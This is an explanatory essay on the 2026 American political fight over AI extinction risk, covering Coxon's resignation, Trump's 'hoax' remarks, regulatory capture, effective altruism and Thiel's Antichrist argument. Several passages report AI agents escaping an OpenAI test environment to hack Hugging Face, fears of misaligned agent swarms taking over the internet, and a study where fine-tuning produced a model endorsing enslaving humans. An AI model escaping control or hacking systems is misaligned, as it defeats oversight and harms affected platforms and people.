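In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown,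 but did not ask for an immediate one.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but continue because they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

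Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the same evening that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, which made progress drastically faster. The second was that he feared a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries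 would then agree on limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay.

Republican leaders responded over the next three days. On 13 September Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies were free to slow down but that Congress should not impose a moratorium. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports his remarks alongside Trump's from the same day. Trump said that whoever wins AI, wins, and complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

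On 14 September Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vance was more guarded. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him telling reporters the same day that he found it strange to see so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt like "a Trojan horse".

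Johnson explained the president's word to reporters on 15 September. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports him saying that everyone had seen this movie before, with the media getting "spun up" and people hearing that they will be dead in ten years. Trump meant, Johnson said, that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Two weeks later Trump and Johnson appeared at the White House with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

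### Is the danger a hoax?

By using the word "hoax", Trump accused people of spreading fears they know to be false, whereas Johnson turned the accusation into a forecast. Hubinger could accept that forecast, because he puts the chance of extinction at 10 or 15 per cent and so thinks people will probably survive the decade. He and Johnson disagree about whether a risk of that size exists, and whether it justifies slowing down.

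Conservative writers often support the forecast by listing earlier alarms. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) compares the fear of AI with fears about the climate, nuclear energy and COVID. The Daily Wire recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years, and that there are now more radiologists than ever. The example is a good reason to distrust confident timelines. Hinton was largely right that machines would become very good at reading scans, but he did not foresee that hospitals would respond to cheaper scans by doing more of them.

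The Daily Wire's writer also complains that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone, and notes that most critical infrastructure has no connection to the internet. That isolation offers some protection, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant that was cut off from the internet, probably on a USB stick. Still, damaging a power station falls far short of causing human extinction, and Coxon's announcement did not explain how AI could go from one to the other. People like Yudkowsky do offer an explanation, but his scenario depends on several disputed premises.

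Hubinger is not unusual among researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. A different group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. More than two thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

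These numbers are opinions that can't be checked against past extinctions. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they answered in late 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed Amodei. But the survey is strong evidence against a hoax in Trump's sense. Respondents weren't selling shares by answering it, and many who were optimistic overall still gave the danger a serious probability; even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means about 400 million expected deaths.

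Trump's view is better supported for present systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. That protection will weaken as the models improve. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

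The administration has not treated every warning about AI as a hoax. The Week reported that in May 2026 it was considering a formal government review of new models before release, because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security officials. An official can consistently worry about hackers and dismiss extinction, but "hoax" is a poor word for a danger that begins with abilities that already worried the same government.

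### The case against Coxon

The Daily Wire made the fullest case against Coxon personally. Its essay calls him an entry-level employee without an impressive technical background who had spent at most five months at Anthropic, and concludes that he arrived intending to quit. It also links him to Newspeak House in London, which it describes as an organisation that runs influence campaigns. It calls him a political operative and suggests that Anthropic may have "deployed" him.

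Coxon's time at Anthropic was short, four months by his account to Axios, but he had already worked at OpenAI since 2023 on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds that he studied mathematics at Cambridge and won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and event venue for young people interested in technology and politics. Several people who now work in AI, including Amodei's chief of staff, visited or went to parties there. The house seems to have been political, but living there does not show that Coxon was a political operative.

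He was well placed to know what his colleagues said in private, and two senior people at Anthropic confirmed it publicly. But neither he nor anyone else has special authority on whether AI will kill everyone. He offered very little on corporate misconduct, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what competition would make it do later. Many people called him a whistleblower, a label he rejects.

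The Daily Wire essay that calls the affair "an op" also says the concerns "still should be taken seriously". Its writer names misalignment as the core risk of AI and wants people he trusts, not Democrats, to put controls in place. He thinks apocalyptic talk makes this harder because it distracts conservatives from hacking, lost jobs and surveillance.

### Who would profit from the rules?

The argument from regulatory capture runs as follows:

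1. Rules for advanced AI cost money to follow, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than start-ups.
2. Large companies are asking for the rules, and regulators would depend on those companies' expertise.
3. The rules would therefore protect large companies from competitors.
4. So the warnings are a business strategy, and governments should not act on them.

The first three steps do happen. In 2009 Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it hard for smaller brands to catch up. The case is a partial answer to Trump's question about industries that seek regulation. It also shows the flaw in the fourth step, because cigarettes were deadly whatever Philip Morris hoped to gain.

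Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his accusers say he wants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he has also called for limits on chip sales to China and for measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Outside evaluators, however, would burden Anthropic itself. The Daily Wire suspects that the company wants a ban on open-source competitors, but the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", meaning models that anyone can download.

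Critics disagree about why Anthropic would want a slowdown. The Daily Wire's writer thinks it wants regulation because OpenAI has overtaken it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Either could be the motive, since a company could want a slowdown to keep its lead or to hold back a rival that is ahead. But if self-interest would lead a company to want a slowdown in both positions, Anthropic's support for one is little evidence that it is acting from self-interest.

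The AI industry is also divided over regulation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the super PAC has spent millions against candidates who tried to regulate AI. Its sister organisation offered influencers $5,000 a video to warn about Chinese AI. Anthropic funds candidates too, through its own group, which favours regulation. The charge of regulatory capture therefore fits Anthropic much better than the industry as a whole, part of which is spending heavily to prevent the rules that would supposedly benefit it.

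Steve Bannon accepts most of the regulatory capture argument but still wants regulation. He told NPR that new rules could give the largest laboratories a competitive "moat" and let them shift financial risk onto the public. Sacks concludes from this that the government should stay out, while Bannon concludes that the companies should not write the rules and that Washington should set up its own regulator. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group on the left, agrees with Bannon that nobody should trust the companies and that Congress should act anyway.

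Sacks's distrust of the companies supports his opposition to regulation only if the government cannot write rules for AI without the companies taking them over. Free-market economists have many examples to support that premise. But Bannon can reply that an unregulated market has also left a handful of companies in charge.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

If a warning is only a business strategy, the person who gives it should stop when it starts to cost them money. Coxon's resignation therefore counts in favour of his sincerity. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he left two months before he would have received any. In November the company held the largest share offering on record.

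Coxon's OpenAI shares have counted against him. On 9 November the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford why he kept them if he thought the technology might destroy humanity. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich suggested that giving them up would strengthen his credibility, and Coxon agreed, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after widespread ridicule he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. Even if Coxon is greedy, he could be right about AI, and most of his former colleagues hold similar shares. But a promise made under public pressure is weaker evidence of sincerity than the money he had already given up.

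The companies' own sacrifices are harder to judge. On 28 September OpenAI abandoned plans to release its latest model because it seemed too dangerous in testing, according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that Hindustan Times republished. Withholding a product costs sales but also advertises the product's power. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it has given up, but they can see whether it lets evaluators in, which it began doing in October without waiting for its competitors.

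People outside the right are also suspicious of the timing. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares. Warnings from people with nothing to sell are better evidence. Alan Turing raised the possibility of danger from AI in the 1950s, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the 2000s, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

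Evidence of a business strategy would instead show executives acting in ways that serve their companies. They might warn the public about extinction while privately lobbying to weaken rules on themselves, support only rules that small companies could not afford, or stop issuing warnings once they had their money. Anthropic has had its money for only a very short time, so it is hard to judge yet on the last of these.

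### The suspicion of effective altruism

Within days of Coxon's post, the idea spread that a network was behind the alarm. Sacks, who had left the czar's job in March but still advised Trump, had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his co-hosts on the "All-In" podcast then suggested the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI poses to the large companies. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that by late September the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo had called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian.

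People who believe the warnings are coordinated cite timing and funding. *Follow the Power*, a defence of Sacks by the newsletter amuse on X, notes that The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. Employees of three advocacy groups shared the post within 15 minutes, although his account had almost no history. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn donates, had recommended grants to all three groups or their affiliates, including $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

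Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. This is coordination in the ordinary sense, so his flat denial to Fox News that he had coordinated with any third party looks incomplete. Press officers routinely arrange announcements this way. This help explains how the post got its first readers, but not why more than 150 million views followed, or why three Republicans, including Ted Cruz, joined 19 Democratic governors and members of Congress in calling for regulation.

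The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, from a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, goes much further. It alleges a premeditated campaign running from the Hugging Face breach to Amodei's essay. Most of its evidence concerns personal and professional ties, including accounts on an effective altruism forum, former employers, a marriage and an old romance. Some of these ties are close. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) notes that Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the movement, used to be Amodei's roommate and is married to his sister, Anthropic's president. But people who share beliefs and friends often react to the same news in the same way without coordinating. The newspaper also describes the employees' letter as a call to slow AI down, although the signatories had asked only for the means to do so.

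Defenders of effective altruism reply that the movement has no leader who could give orders. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a participant at the movement's New York conference who calls it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". This is only a partial answer, because a few large donors can set the movement's priorities without leading it.

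Some conservatives object to the ethics of effective altruism as well as its influence. The White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the blogger DataRepublican traces the shrimp reference to research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement. The research gave 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, although DataRepublican acknowledges that the researchers did not present this as a ratio of absolute worth. Conservatives who think people owe more to their own children and country than to strangers or animals have a real disagreement with effective altruists. But that disagreement has no bearing on AI risk, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people these conservatives put first.

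Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He argues that effective altruists took up an old warning and gave it priority because so many future lives were at stake. The Economist's editorial finds them admirable but dangerous. It notes that they helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic and, by adding competitors, have probably sped AI up, an irony their accusers tend to miss.

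### Anthropic's critics in the safety movement

The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic just before the company's IPO, which counts against the claim that effective altruists raise the alarm for Anthropic's benefit. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the center released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally in February. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

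The centre itself has received effective altruist money. One signatory was Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute appears in The Stanford Review's account of the network. These people share Sacks's distrust of Anthropic but think the danger is real, so they want more restraint on the company. Not every signatory agrees about the danger. The list included accelerationists and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival.

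Someone who believes in the network could answer that its members have fallen out, but then they are no longer running one campaign for one company. Coxon also does not fit the role he was given in September. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its San Francisco headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on self-improving AI, and told a reporter it was "insane" that for-profit companies were building the technology at all.

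## The argument that controlling AI leads to censorship and world government

A warning about AI can be sincere, and even correct, and still lead to a terrible remedy. Some of the best-known figures on the tech right argue that frightened people will give somebody the power to control AI, and that this power will do more harm than the machines would have done. In full, the argument runs:

1. Whoever controls AI controls much of what people know, because people increasingly ask a chatbot instead of looking things up.
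2. Safety rules put that control in few hands, those of regulators and a small number of approved companies.
3. AI threatens the whole world, so national rules cannot contain it, and people will demand a worldwide authority.
4. An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would be a tyranny that nobody could leave.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, focuses on censorship, while Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, focuses on world government. A conservative can easily share one fear without the other, for example by thinking that chatbots lean left but that talk of a world state is far-fetched.

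### "Orwellian" AI

In November 2025, while he still worked at the White House, Sacks said on a podcast that the real danger resembled George Orwell's *1984* more than *The Terminator*. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him as saying that "woke AI" almost trivialises the problem. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning a system that lies, distorts its answers and rewrites history to serve a political agenda.

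Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument a year earlier. According to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a project of a conservative media watchdog, he said that political control of AI would be "1,000 times more dangerous" than political control of social media, because AI will enter most sectors of society. A biased AI might hide posts, as a biased social network can, but it might also mark a pupil's essay, screen her job application and decide whether she gets a mortgage.

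Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* (2025) summarises how Republicans think regulation produces the bias. State laws against "algorithmic discrimination", such as Colorado's 2024 law, hold developers responsible for unequal results. If an AI rejects more applicants from one group, its developer has a reason to train it to remove the difference, even if the rejections were fair. Democrats reply that without such laws people have little protection from a system that discriminates against them or makes mistakes.

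Conservatives often cite the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and requests for America's founders or a pope produced similar errors. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

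A 2025 experiment by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall provides broader evidence. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. Readers placed nearly all the leading models left of centre. Democrats saw the slant too, though less of it than Republicans. Everyone saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The experiment measured how answers looked to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

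A chatbot's political slant also seems to influence its users. Jillian Fisher and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed political questions with a deliberately biased chatbot moved toward its position, even when it opposed their own party's.

This evidence is much better support for the claim that AI shapes what people know than for the claim that safety rules are to blame. No regulator made Google generate those images of soldiers. Conservatives can reply that President Biden's 2023 order on AI made equity a goal and that companies responded to that signal. But a few companies already controlled the leading models, because training one is very expensive.

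Jon Stokes, writing for Blaze Media, sees a contest between concentrated and dispersed power behind every dispute about AI, including whether models should be "woke" or "based" (the online right's word for boldly unfashionable). He belongs to the open-source camp, which wants models that people can run on their own laptops and alter to suit their values. A government would find such models very hard to censor, but also hard to recall if somebody used one to design a virus.

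### The July 2025 order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its examples include pictures like Gemini's and a chatbot's answer that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which means prioritizing accuracy and indicating uncertainty. It must also show "ideological neutrality", which means its developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgements, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the principles, the vendor pays to remove the system. The order does not regulate what companies sell to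 private customers.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and names no right-wing equivalent, so an administration is deciding which ideas count as ideology. Supporters can argue that the government, like any customer, has a right to choose what it buys. But a company that sells much the same model to everyone may find it easier to give all its customers the government's version. Someone who fears Orwellian AI should worry about any administration having that power.

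### How a model acquires its values

Political neutrality is hard to mandate because developers don't write a model's opinions into it directly. A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. After this stage, it will continue a communist pamphlet as readily as a sermon. Companies then shape its character in two main ways.

One training method uses human raters, who compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, following the company's guidelines. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. If raters tend to find a certain kind of answer about immigration cruel, the language model learns to avoid it, although nobody told it to take a side.

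The other method, constitutional AI, was introduced by Anthropic in 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI does much of the comparing of answers that raters would otherwise do. An early version of Anthropic's list drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A populist who distrusts the UN might reasonably ask who chose that document.

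Removing political bias from a model is difficult. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models still leaned left, most strongly on climate, energy and labour unions. The training data may have skewed them, or accuracy on some subjects may favour one party. Either way, a developer could struggle to satisfy both of the July order's principles.

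Conservatives ask whose values go into a model, while alignment researchers ask whether anybody can put values in reliably. Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers illustrate both problems. Conservatives object to the decision by Google's staff to promote diversity, but the staff did not intend the system to produce Black Nazis, so it also failed to follow its makers' intentions.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. Its answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Replacing a company's progressive staff with conservatives would not prevent this kind of unexpected behavior.

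If researchers learned to instil values in AI exactly, conservatives' concern about propaganda would also become more urgent. At present, lapses and absurdities in an AI's output would expose a company that tried to use it for propaganda. With exact control, the company could produce whatever slant it liked, and users might never notice.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel says the Antichrist could be a person, a type or a system, and has lectured on the subject in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville.

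Thiel's argument starts from a plot hole in two old stories, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In each, a charismatic man takes over the world, but neither author convincingly explains how. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel said the period since 1945 provides the explanation, because people will accept a surveillance state they would otherwise refuse if they think the alternative is the end of the world. In his account, the Antichrist would therefore rise by talking constantly about Armageddon, under the slogan "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

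Thiel and Sam Wolfe develop the idea through literature in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets set up a world government to protect the planet. Thiel and Wolfe compare this with the 1946 propaganda film *One World or None*, which presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a choice between life and death. That choice has only one answer, so they prefer to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", because both options are plainly bad and a Christian can reply "Neither".

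Thiel is blunter in his lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Gizmodo points out that Yudkowsky is an awkward choice because Thiel once funded him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that in Thiel's account the legionnaires do not know they serve the Antichrist. They sincerely want to prevent disaster, but the treaties and AI moratoriums they ask for would later help a tyrant.

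In Thiel's theory, people would drift into one-world governance for lack of another idea, without any conspiracy. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account by his friend and fellow Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, quotes Thiel calling it the "default political solution" to existential risks.

Thiel is suspicious of moral agreement as well as government. A second essay in First Things, from July 2026, discusses the theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that a shared "world ethos" would bring peace between religions and so between nations. In the passages translated in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel likens this aim to the Antichrist's promise of peace. That autumn, he told audiences in Nashville that Obama and Pope Leo were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many people who work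 on AI, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

Thiel expects a world state to become a tyranny because it would have no rival and there would be nowhere outside it to go. He compared it to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and joked about how high its taxes would be. He also argued that stopping people from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

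He told the Hoover Institution that the inventions of the last century or two have an "apocalyptic dimension", and he accepts that AI, like nuclear weapons, is dangerous. But he thinks it is "even more dangerous not to do them", because people in an economy without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and turn to autocrats. He also concedes that a world state might fail at its sole purpose, and that an AI could still go out of control under it.

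Thiel says people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but much more about the Antichrist, because nobody else worries about it. This is odd reasoning from a critic of effective altruism, which also prioritises neglected problems. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

### Objections to Thiel

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His stronger objection is that if regulators are the Antichrist's soldiers, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is good.

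The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* argues that Thiel's own AI technology is helping to build the intrusive government he fears. Palantir sells data analysis to governments, and a world state that watched everyone would need something like it. Thiel admits a similar difficulty about America. He hopes it will hold the Antichrist back, but says any power strong enough to do so is also strong enough to become the Antichrist's empire.

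Another objection from the right appears in Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, which asks why a tyrant would halt the technology that gives him his power. Thiel and Wolfe suggest an answer in their reading of *One Piece*, a Japanese comic whose World Government suppresses a lost technology but itself uses a weapon like a nuclear bomb. A ruler would only need to stop other people's research. He would then keep the best AI for himself, which makes Thiel's fear hard to distinguish from the researchers' fear of a small group with sole control of AI.

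### Permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe

According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that people who talk about existential risks should include a totalitarian world state among them. Bostrom had already done so in a 2002 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His examples include a repressive global regime and, very close to Thiel's idea of the Antichrist, a misguided world government that stops technological progress.

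In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, likewise counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

The economist Bryan Caplan made Thiel's point about escape in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that totalitarian states have lost wars to outsiders, or lost confidence when their people saw that outsiders lived better, but that a world state would have no outsiders. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

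Bostrom is still an understandable target for Thiel. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy for almost anyone. Bostrom concludes that civilisation might then need extremely effective policing and global governance, and he imagines everybody wearing a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Thiel treats this as a programme, but Bostrom says only that it might be necessary if such an invention appeared, and he warns that the same powers could make a tyranny permanent.

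Thiel and the researchers therefore largely agree about what would count as a catastrophe but disagree about the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but add a 3 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support it. If the treaty instead added a 9 per cent risk of tyranny, the same person should oppose it. Nobody can reliably determine the real figures.

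### A treaty to inspect every large data centre

A treaty might send inspectors to every large data centre in the world to make sure that nobody trains an AI above an agreed size. The inspectors would need a register of advanced chips, a right to enter buildings and a way to check what the chips are doing. Somebody would also have to punish violators.

Controlling advanced AI does not require monitoring everything people do on their computers. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. Checking what those data centres compute is harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary business without reading customers' data.

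Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to count uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. It has no soldiers and cannot arrest anyone. It can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of five great powers can veto action. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

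More than half a century of nuclear inspection has not produced a world government, which counts against Thiel's argument. But the inspectors' powers did grow. They missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and their agency afterwards gained wider access in countries that agreed to it.

AI inspectors would face stronger pressure to expand their reach. As training methods improve, a smaller computer can do what once took a large data centre, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitoring or limit research into better methods. MIRI researchers drafted an agreement in 2025 that would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a single rack, and would restrict some AI research. Restricting research would probably limit what scientists could publish, so the agreement begins to resemble the censorship that Sacks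 fears and the halt to science that Thiel fears.

Withdrawal from an AI treaty would also be a problem, because someone who thinks that the first uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone cannot let a country leave and build one, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty enforced that way would be far from a world state, because countries would keep their own taxes, courts and elections, but they could not opt out of the rule against dangerous AI.

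Treaty advocates would answer that a worldwide danger does not always require a world government. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a global police force. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and a country that wants superintelligence may not accept one. Advocates would have to rely on America and China fearing each other's AI enough to monitor each other.

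Thiel would probably hear "peace and safety" in all this, but he has left some room for treaties. He told the Hoover Institution that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will hold out for better terms. By that logic, America should send a negotiator who dislikes AI treaties. That negotiator might insist on an expiry date, a veto and a short list of forbidden activities. An advocate who feared tyranny as well as extinction could accept many of those terms.

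### Hammond's middle position

Thiel and Wolfe want a "third way" between tyranny and destruction, but Thiel has refused to give his audiences a formula for it. Samuel Hammond, an AI researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, uses the same phrase and is more specific. In a 2026 interview summarised by Blaze Media, he said that America is on a "knife edge" between "a Chinese-style panopticon", meaning total surveillance, and anarchy. He wants a state that is strong enough to enforce property, contracts and rights but is bound by the rule of law.

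Hammond thinks that AI as a whole, like electricity, is too broad a category to regulate easily. Narrower dangers are easier to define, such as the design of new bioweapons or malware that can act on its own. Rules of this kind largely avoid Sacks's complaint, because an inspector can check whether a model helps to make a virus without examining how it depicts the Founding Fathers.

It is less clear what would keep the strong state within its limits. Hammond himself points out that democracies have committed genocide. A government that learned to test models for dangerous biological knowledge could later test them for opinions, and the July 2025 order already sets political conditions for the models that agencies buy. American courts and voters can restrain their own government but would have much less power over an international inspectorate, so Hammond's answer works better for domestic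 controls than for a treaty.

He also considers it very fortunate that a friendly American company was the first to build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because the United States could repair its software before others caught up. A treaty would have made the repairs less urgent if every country had obeyed it, but if China had secretly broken it, China could have found the flaws first.

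## The argument that losing to China is the greater danger

President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI down is that China would then overtake America. Someone can make this argument while accepting that AI is dangerous, as long as a Chinese victory looks worse. It runs:

1. The first country to build the most capable AI will gain a lasting advantage over every other.
2. China will not slow down, whatever America does.
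3. American restraint would therefore add a danger, Chinese domination, and remove none.

"Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September 2026. They had asked whether the industry needed stricter regulation or a slower pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the risks. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but his argument about China does not depend on that claim. In July he had told CNBC that AI needed some guardrails, "but you want to do as little as possible", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

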